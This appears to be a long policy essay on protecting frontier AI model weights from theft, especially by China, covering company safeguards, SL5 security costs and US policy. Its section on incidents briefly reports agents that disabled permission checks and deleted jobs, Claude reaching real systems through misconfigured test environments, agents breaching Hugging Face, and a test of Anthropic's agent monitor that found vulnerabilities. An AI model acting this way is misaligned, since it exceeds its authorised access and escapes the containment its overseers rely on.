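In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models. They had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get access to any model weights.

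Two weeks can be long enough to copy some of a model's abilities, though. In its August report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they improve the thief's model. With a working key, a short program could easily collect that many in two weeks, at about 700 a day. Anthropic has not reported that the contractors did this. But the incident weakens the assumption that outsiders can't distil a model before its release, because a leaked key can give them the same access as an employee or tester.

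In a longer lapse, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on its conversations with the contractors who rate its answers. This affected about 133 million exchanges and some 50,000 people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious matter in the August report. The setting that switched the filters off also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught, which helps to explain why nobody noticed. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

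These filters have nothing to do with theft, but Anthropic announced them in the same 2025 report as its controls on weights, and described them as part of its protections again in February 2026. It seems to have believed what it wrote both times. A company can therefore be honest about its security and still be wrong for eleven months. It could just as easily misconfigure a control that blocks transfers of weights and assume that the control was working.

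Another incident shows the limits of Anthropic's monitoring of its staff. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company did not log this employee's use of AI. The agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. A human insider who copied files would not have left such an obvious sign.

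A member of METR's staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor these agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is the closest thing to an independent test in the public record, but it did not test the security of the model weights.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI traces to agents taking a hacking test, is also evidence about containment. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude got into real computer systems because a test environment run by an outside company was misconfigured. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest case occurred in April and went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

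In these cases an internet connection was open when people believed it was closed. Caps on outgoing data depend on knowing about every such connection. The incidents also show why the speed of detection matters. If a cap stretches a theft to 30 days, a company that notices within a week can stop it before all the weights are gone, but a company that takes three months will only have delayed the loss. The incidents don't show that a thief could get the weights out, because the systems that hold weights are probably under much tighter control than a test environment at another firm.

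### Anthropic's roadmap

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic says it hopes publishing them will push its departments to work together, and that it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to reach them.

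Karnofsky defends the looser approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits the old policy with getting the whole company to work on ASL-3, but thinks some of its requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". The ASL-3 work had concentrated on a few measures, above all the cap on outgoing data. He also writes that he now better understands how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers.

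Anthropic's goal most relevant to defending against Chinese intelligence was a pair of ambitious research projects it calls "moonshot R&D". One was a prototype of how its most important work would run under extreme security. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed the target date for this phase from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had moved the people and money to more ordinary improvements across its security, which it expected to do more good in the short run.

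Anthropic added that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that the isolated networks RAND calls for at SL5 were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal. It had built environments in which it ran real workloads to measure how much the restrictions reduced productivity. It had also studied which systems would take longest to change before it could work on networks with no outside connection, and listed the controls it would need. It has begun introducing these controls in its real systems and plans to run models in isolated environments soon.

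Anthropic had not built physical security to match because it gave priority to other work. This matters because Habryka complained that people inside cloud providers' data centres could open the machines. In the same update, Anthropic did set new goals for the physical security of data centres, as it is now building its own data centres.

The other project tests whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live service, and now attaches a cryptographic signature to all internal traffic of this kind. The signatures have caught one rare and harmless error. Such a check could also help against theft, because a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, which a cap on outgoing data has to let through.

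The general improvements that took priority in May are due on 1 July 2027, and Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by then. But it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. A thief could therefore have several months to steal the model that Aschenbrenner most fears losing before the planned improvements are in place. Anthropic expects to have met most of its other goals by early 2027, including searchable logs of its AI development, due on 1 January.

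The penalty for missing a goal is also smaller than under the old policy, which could have required a pause in training. When Anthropic postponed the prototype, it only had to explain the delay on a web page. It did so promptly and gave a reason that others can assess. Outsiders know less about delays at every other developer.

Anthropic made a checkable claim about another goal in the roadmap, building a system that automatically attacks the company's own safeguards. It declared the goal complete in October. It compared the system with the best entries from a public contest on eight biological questions and three generations of filters, and the system matched or beat the humans in all 24 comparisons, usually within two days. Anthropic has published no comparable result for attempts to steal its weights.

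Habryka had argued for years that no company could withstand state hackers without drastic changes, and that Anthropic would rewrite its security requirement before it took effect. He says that when he warned that China would steal the weights, people eager to beat China dismissed him because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. If his account is fair, the old framework made other protections seem less necessary by leading people to think the problem was already being handled.

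### OpenAI's controls for Astra

OpenAI faced the first real test of its rule on Critical models in August 2026. On the 6th it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

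Eleven days later, Axios reported that a significant number of research jobs involving Astra or cyberattacks had still not met the tougher standard. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it designated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

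OpenAI's rule halts work on a Critical model until the company has specified suitable controls. OpenAI went further in one respect by imposing restrictions when it couldn't rule out that a model was Critical, more than three weeks before it formally designated the model Critical. Delaying work for weeks sets a company back in a competitive market, so the pause is better evidence that OpenAI takes security seriously than a promise would be.

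But OpenAI continued development work that met the new requirements, so whether it kept its rule depends on whether those requirements amounted to a Critical standard on 7 August. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that standard, so outsiders still can't tell what it settled on. They learned of the designation and OpenAI's assessment of its own safeguards from the same post.

The weights also existed before the controls did, so a thief who copied an early version of Astra in July would have faced only the security that OpenAI applied to less dangerous models. This gap is probably unavoidable for a company that tightens security in response to tests.

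OpenAI wrote far more about dangers other than theft. In September it named two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm in cyberspace, through malicious users and through its own unauthorised actions. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not mention theft there. The public therefore knows hardly anything about how hard Astra is to steal, though it knows a good deal about how hard the model is to misuse through OpenAI's service.

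No outsider has reported checking the controls that protect model weights. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, which is separate from testing how well the company guards the model.

### Google, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies seems to have published as detailed an account of its weight security as Anthropic has. Google's framework recommends security levels but lets the company accept less, so outsiders can learn little from the recommendation about how well Gemini is actually protected. Google does have the advantages of running its own data centres and having defended valuable systems against state hackers for many years.

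Google also failed to stop an insider, Linwei Ding, who copied confidential documents for about eleven months. This happened before Google had a safety framework, and a company can guard weights more tightly than documents. The case still suggests that a large security organisation can overlook a single employee for a long time.

xAI's claim that its security is sufficient against motivated non-state attackers could be tested, but the company doesn't seem to have published the results of any such test. Meta's promises applied only once a model reached a dangerous level, and Meta itself decided whether a model had reached it. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether either company has complied.

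### What outsiders estimate

Lisa Thiergart, an AI security specialist outside the companies, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. The Financial Times' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026. If both estimates are right, security improved only a little in a year and a half, while the models became much more valuable to a thief.

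The estimates are limited by what people inside or close to the companies were willing to say, and the Financial Times' sources are anonymous. A company can also meet SL4 in some areas and SL2 in others, which a single number doesn't show. Gladstone AI had a better basis in one respect, because it spent a year researching data centres, but its report of a theft is too vague to show how secure any one company is.

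The outside estimates are consistent with Anthropic's account of its own security and don't show that it has broken its own rules. ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Anthropic's disclosures suggest that it mostly does what it promised, though it sometimes finds gaps late. For OpenAI, the evidence is a few weeks in which it held back to its own disadvantage and a standard that nobody outside the company has seen. There is too little evidence to judge the other developers.

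Independent evaluators working inside the companies could largely establish whether developers have met their security requirements. They could check how low the cap on outgoing data is, how many exceptions remain and how many people can reach the weights, then publish their conclusions without details that would help a thief. Anthropic has committed to hosting such evaluators and set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support them. Its plans emphasise access to models and internal information, so the evaluators would also need explicit permission to examine the defences around the weights.

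## What strong security costs and how much time it could buy

No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much strong security slows its research. Anthropic ran real workloads under extreme restrictions in 2026 but doesn't seem to have released the results. Any estimate of how much strong security would shrink the American lead therefore has to start from what the measures would require of a working laboratory.

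### Working at SL4 and SL5

RAND's measures for SL4 don't include complete isolation, so a company could probably keep serving customers from the same systems. But the company would need new hardware, and researchers could no longer move large files out of the protected systems quickly.

SL5 would require far bigger changes. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They worked with about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies, and thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions.

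Under the draft, a developer trains its most sensitive models and uses them for research on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building. Engineers must test and sign every program before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. This would slow anyone who trains a model, fine-tunes it or studies its inner workings, since even a small change has to go through the same process. Elsewhere on the network, AI models can run experiments on confined machines with code that has not passed a full human review.

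Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing data, so a thief who defeats every other defence still can't get the weights out. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. This may rule out training one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list among their main open questions. They suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange their updates by drive once a day. A full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes, which is easy to carry. But each site would work for a day without the others' latest results. A company that trained at one site instead might have to use fewer chips.

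The buildings would resemble government facilities for handling secret intelligence. They would have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, interlocking doors at every entrance, and shielded cabinets for the computers, because spies can extract information from the radio signals that electronics give off. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. Staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the American government's, and those with more access would have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept restrictions after leaving. Some researchers would refuse these terms, and a competitor that didn't impose them could hire those researchers.

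The draft concentrates on measures that a company must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and setting up staff vetting. Chips are the clearest example. SL5 needs chips that block the host server from accessing their memory, encrypt traffic between them and resist tampering. Designers have to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, and a company can't add tamper protection to chips it has already installed. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short, partly because their memory protection depends on the server's main processor.

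A model on an isolated network also can't serve customers over the internet, so a company would have to keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one from ordinary data centres. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less once a developer comes close to automating AI research, because the company would then earn more by using its model for research than by serving customers with it.

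### Anthropic's six-week delay

The best evidence of how much security delays AI development comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed its next model. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the main stage of training, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends.

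Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another or six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Security accounts for only part of the delay, since alignment work filled some of the time. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress, because researchers could keep improving their methods while the big training run waited.

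Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving over 100 more, including some senior technical leaders. The company also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. This work probably has value beyond this one model, so the effort per model should fall.

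In the prospectus it filed in October before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a new model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. Outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But the post also says the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

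Spending money and chips on security shortens the lead less than slowing down research does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times as much computing power with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a country that gave up ten per cent of its computing power would fall back once, by about two weeks to a month. If its researchers worked ten per cent more slowly, it would fall further behind every year.

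### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose America leads China by six months, and strong security makes every American developer ten per cent slower, which shortens the lead by 1.2 months a year. If a theft would wipe out all six months for good, then by the test applied earlier to Aschenbrenner's argument, security breaks even when it cuts the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6). A cut from 50 per cent to 25 per cent would be enough, but a cut from 25 per cent to ten per cent would not.

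Most thefts would do less lasting damage. A stolen model that made research ten times faster would permanently shorten the lead by 5.4 months, which raises the break-even point to about 22 points. If it only doubled the speed of research, the permanent loss would be three months and the break-even point 40 points. If it didn't speed up research at all, the lead would recover on its own, but the time lost to security would not.

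For thefts of that last kind, it makes more sense to compare the average lead over the whole period. With a six-month lead, one theft a year lowers the average by 1.5 months, and a theft every three months lowers it by 4.5 months. The table shows how far security must reduce the chance that China steals in one of these patterns.

| How long the ten per cent slowdown lasts | Average lead lost to security (months) | Cut needed if China would steal once a year | Cut needed if China would steal every three months |
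|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.6 | 40 points | 13 points |
| Two years | 1.2 | 80 points | 27 points |
| Three years | 1.8 | Not worth it even if it stops every theft | 40 points |

Repeated theft makes strong security much more worthwhile, because each theft wipes out whatever lead was regained since the last one. A long slowdown in research makes it less worthwhile, because a slowdown of ten per cent would erase the six-month lead in five years, even without any theft. This favours preparing strong security early but applying the measures that slow researchers only when a stolen model would greatly speed up China's research.

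The example also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if Americans slowed down. ChinaTalk doubts this, because Chinese companies do much of their work by following American ones closely. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they couldn't follow. If a ten per cent slowdown in America also made Chinese developers five per cent slower, a year of security would shorten the lead by 0.6 months, and the first break-even point would fall from 20 points to ten.

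The result is worse if only one American company accepts the slowdown. Suppose it starts a month ahead of its closest American competitor. If it works ten per cent slower, it loses that month in ten months. The competitor then has the best American model, and the American lead depends on the competitor's security instead of the slower company's.

### Why one company may spend too little

A company that considers only its own losses will buy less security than the country needs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a theft by 20 points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion and the rest of the country $20 billion, the measure saves the company $0.4 billion on average and the country as a whole $4.4 billion. The measure is worth its cost to the country, but the company would lose money by paying for it.

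Members of the RAND team behind *Securing AI Model Weights* made this argument in a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Their example is a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a war. The weakness wouldn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay for protection. Like Aschenbrenner, they add that competition discourages any one company from being the first to pay for it.

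The proposal cited Google DeepMind's plan to apply only SL2 to models that make mass-casualty attacks much easier. Google has since raised that recommendation to SL2+, so companies have made some progress voluntarily. Anthropic also took on some of the burden alone through its delay. According to Tech Trenches, however, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This is the pressure that the proposal describes.

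A legal minimum would remove much of this pressure, at least among American companies. Anthropic has proposed a federal framework that includes security requirements for weights and infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November Amodei also proposed that developers assess security risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and that regulators be able to block either step. Such a rule would apply before there were finished weights to steal. Complying would still reduce the American lead, because Chinese developers would not have to follow the rule.

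### The case for government help

RAND's team expected companies to need the national-security community's help to reach SL5. One reason, according to the Task Force's draft, is staff vetting. Companies can legally use only some sources to check job applicants, while an intelligence agency may know whom a foreign service has approached. Thiergart and colleagues think vetting by companies may not be enough against the strongest states, and suggest that companies could seek classified contracts, intelligence from the government or new legal powers.

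IFP's proposal goes further and calls for a national sprint towards SL5 over two to three years, led by the White House. Its main steps include:

- Government agencies would share anti-tampering technology that they have so far kept to themselves, and develop ways to screen AI companies' staff.
- The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins, to find weaknesses.
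- After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would fund small secure sites that can run finished models but not train them from scratch.
- Government and industry would then build full-scale SL5 data centres. The government would own them, and companies would help to run them, as they do at the national laboratories.

According to the proposal, the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars and are unlikely to be built without government support. That is a large sum for one company to spend on security, though Astral Codex Ten notes that American companies already spend hundreds of billions on data centres.

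IFP wants the government to have the tools ready but not necessarily in use, and argues that developing them doesn't by itself slow AI progress. This fits the break-even example, in which most of the harm to the lead comes from using strict security for years. But even if the Task Force succeeds, a company would need up to six months to switch on SL5, which is as long as the whole lead in the example. The company would have to decide whether to switch before it knew how capable its next model would be, or else leave the finished model less protected for months. The small secure sites could shorten this gap, since the proposal would use them for emergency protection of models found to be critical only after training.

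If Anthropic is right that its models could do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, neither plan is likely to be ready in time for the first models that can automate research. Government protection can also fail, as it did in 2013 when Edward Snowden, who had a security clearance, copied secret NSA files. Still, a state would probably need longer to get past government defences than those of companies at or below SL3, and delay alone protects the lead as long as newer models keep renewing it.

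### Using a secure lead to slow down

Strong security can reduce the lead, but it may also make the lead useful. Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to make time for safety work succeeds only if nobody steals the best model in the meantime.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that a coordinated approach could provide that time without sacrificing the American lead. He also argues that Beijing must not overtake America and its allies during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. To prevent that, he supports limits on chip exports, stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation.

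The American lead alone is too short to allow a slowdown of a year or two. If Chinese developers keep their own pace, every month by which America delays a given capability shortens its lead by a month, and Amodei puts the lead at six to 12 months at most times. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that the lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down alone. Even if Chinese companies could no longer follow American ones, ChinaTalk's estimate implies a lead of only 13 to 14 months, which a slowdown of the same length would use up. A two-year slowdown would require China to slow down too, or chip controls to hold it back further.

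Shorter delays look less likely to use up the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from release for longer would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. That benefit depends on weight security, because a model kept in-house for another six months is harder to distil but just as easy to steal, and China would have more reason to steal it.

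In November, Anthropic adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. It wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A thief who copied a model on the first day of the wait could use it for research immediately. Under the longer wait, Chinese researchers who stole a model could have its help two or three months before the Americans who built it.

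### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic applied similar reasoning in the February 2026 version of its policy. It promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can double the pace of AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That argument should follow its recommendations for the industry, which at that level of capability include security of about SL4. A clear lead could therefore turn SL4 from a recommendation into a condition for Anthropic to continue.

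Anthropic's promise to delay lasts only while it believes that it has a significant lead. If it discovered that China had stolen the model, it would presumably no longer have to wait, but if it didn't notice the theft, it would go on waiting while China used the model. Weight security is therefore necessary for the promise to work as intended, but it isn't sufficient, because an American competitor with a similar model would also end the duty to delay. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise will seldom apply for long, however well Anthropic guards its weights.

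Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' protections, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise no longer applies if even one competitor, American or Chinese, can't show this. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. This second promise could still help spread better weight security if companies tell each other what they have built.

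OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, like Google's framework, allows the company to lower its own requirements. OpenAI may do so if a competitor releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. A theft could lead to such a change if a Chinese company released a model built on stolen American weights without comparable safeguards.

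In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His example from October, as Tech Trenches quotes it, is that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. These are the company's own accounts, but they make it more plausible that a leader would use extra time for safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further than Amodei and thinks the American lead is large enough that fear of China is not a strong objection to reasonable precautions.

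A secure lead might still not persuade China to slow down. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei wants America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two countries. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the piece, cutting off chips to the country behind does not end the sprint, but a greater fear of catastrophe in that country does. If the model is right, better weight security would limit what China gains by sprinting, but Beijing would slow down only if it also came to see the technology as dangerous.

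## Whether critics who stress the race with China accept the security provisions

Critics who stress the race with China oppose restraint by American AI developers because they think China would use the time to overtake them. That is also a reason for them to support weight security, since theft helps China catch up too. They are often vague about how much they would give up for weight security, so this section distinguishes three degrees of acceptance.

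A critic who stresses the race with China can accept the security provisions to three degrees. The first is wanting to keep the weights of American models out of Chinese hands. The second is also wanting developers or the government to spend money and effort on doing so. The third is accepting a framework rule that holds back a model's training or release until its security is adequate. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained such a rule, and OpenAI still has one for Critical models.

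Third-degree rules differ in how much they reduce the American lead. A pause in training delays the next model. A rule that delays release still lets the company's own researchers use the finished model, and ChinaTalk expected longer release delays to preserve the lead. Someone who cares mainly about the race therefore has good reason to resist a pause in training but much less reason to resist a delay in release.

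### The Trump administration's plans and orders

In July 2025 three White House officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the introduction to the *2025 AI Action Plan*, the administration's strategy for winning the AI race. They wrote that America "must prevent our advanced technologies from being misused or stolen by malicious actors". Under the plan, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Homeland Security and Commerce departments would help leading developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders.

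The plan's toughest security language covers the government's own use of AI. Data centres that run models for the military and the intelligence agencies must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly the attackers RAND had in mind for SL5. The administration thus accepts that some models should be protected from China's best agencies. But the plan sets no such standard for companies that keep equally capable commercial models in ordinary data centres.

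Elsewhere in the plan, the White House asks for fewer rules and a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It tells agencies to consider limiting AI funding for states whose regulations might make the money less effective, but promises not to interfere with prudent state laws. California's law, which lets the state fine a company for breaking its published security promises, could count as a prudent law or as a reason to limit funding.

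In 2026 the administration nearly adopted a rule on release. A draft order that Politico published on 22 May would have given the government 90 days to examine the most capable models. Trump postponed signing it because he feared that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). The order he signed on 2 June shortened the period to 30 days, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports, and participation is voluntary.

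In that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump made it American policy to protect intellectual property from "theft by adversaries". He also ruled out the third degree of acceptance, at least as a general rule, since the section on frontier models gives no agency the power to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The section requires suitable protection against hackers and insiders when the government gets early access to a model, but the order doesn't require the developer to guard its own copy equally well.

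Three days later Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which contains his clearest offer to help with security. It gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The government may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, stage mock attacks, strengthen data centres, and join security research that companies can't do alone.

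Most of these measures match what RAND's researchers and IFP asked for, especially the help with vetting. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes guarding frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries as one of the memorandum's two main aims, alongside closer partnerships with AI companies. But companies can decline the help, and the work depends on funding from Congress. The administration doesn't appear to have announced which companies have joined.

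The administration came close to the third degree once, when it restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until Anthropic added safeguards. But it was concerned about misuse by authorised customers, and Anthropic had no published rule from which it could know what to expect. So officials who reject mandatory review in principle were willing to impose a delay when a particular model worried them.

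Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* for the Arms Control Association, reads the two June directives as a turn towards caution. He attributes the change to models that got around their restrictions, Mythos's skill at finding flaws in software, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, but doesn't mention Chinese theft of weights as a reason. If he is right, the administration did more because of the models' danger and a struggle over who controls them, whereas it had wanted to protect the American lead from the start without making any rule for developers.

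Officials continued to oppose mandatory rules after June. At a conference in August, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that a "regulatory regime" would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The risk of obsolescence is a serious objection to a law that lists specific security measures, since attackers change their methods, but a weaker one to a law that sets a goal, such as resisting most operations by leading states, and lets each company choose how to meet it.

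### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical checks during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the checks work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

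None of the four commitments mentions the theft of weights. The signatories promised to monitor models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to keep models from breaking into other systems. The accord therefore concerns what a model might do. It came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor could still examine weight security if a company counted it among its controls, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method.

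The accord covers the behaviour of models, which critics who stress the race usually regard as the safety movement's concern. One might expect an administration focused on the race to do almost the reverse, accepting the security rules in safety frameworks and rejecting the rest. The companies had more reason to want an accord on behaviour than one on weight security, because break-ins by their own models had embarrassed them in public, whereas nobody had shown that China had stolen their weights.

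Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Anthropic's policy recommends weaker protection between developers that belong to a credible, industry-wide safety regime. As long as Washington refuses to build such a regime with Beijing, American developers have no reason to relax their defences against Chinese companies.

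The government's own safety framework under the June order is hard to assess because, as Conner (2026) wrote in October in *The Many Open Questions*, officials had not published it. Outsiders didn't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. In his title, Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that companies may find the voluntary programme hard to refuse. The framework could contain strict rules on weight security, but the public has no evidence of any.

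In November the administration took further steps against China without restricting American developers. It issued rules to limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Officials also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, describes this as a way to discourage Chinese AI while still opposing regulation more broadly.

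### David Sacks

Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI until 2026, has stated the race argument more bluntly than most. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". By that standard he should value weight security highly, because a single theft could shrink that lead more than any safety rule he has opposed. The introduction he signed in 2025 puts him at the first degree, and the plan's offer of government help puts him at the second.

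Sacks's record on rules points the other way. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, says Sacks was among those who pushed back against the draft order with the 90-day review. That is one outsider's account, and the review was about models' hacking abilities, so it doesn't show what Sacks thinks of a rule on weight security, which he doesn't appear to have addressed in public. Still, a delay before release should worry a race-minded critic least, so his reported opposition makes it unlikely that he would accept a pause in training.

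In the summer of 2026, Sacks changed his estimate of the lead. The Cipher Brief reports his view that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had caught up with the models that OpenAI and Anthropic then offered. If he is right, China would gain little by stealing a model that American customers can already use. It would still gain from stealing an unreleased one, so his claim supports concentrating security on the models that companies keep in-house. It also makes delay look more harmful to people who share his view, since they think little of the lead remains.

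Sacks also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's chip sales abroad. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and worries about AI risk, argues that this weakens the race argument, because people who believed it would want to deny China chips. Each additional chip China buys also makes a stolen model more useful to it. Nvidia answers that Chinese developers who buy American chips will keep depending on American technology. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't reduce what China could do with stolen weights in the meantime.

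### The case that secrecy doesn't work

Other critics who stress the race with China reject the security provisions altogether, because they think companies can't keep weights or methods from China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued this in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 letter. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from making theft difficult. In his view, closing models would leave a few large companies and America's rivals with the best AI, while start-ups and universities went without.

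Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a similar argument on X in March of that year while arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who defended its decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen compared AGI to the atomic bomb and called American AI labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*). He concluded that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized".

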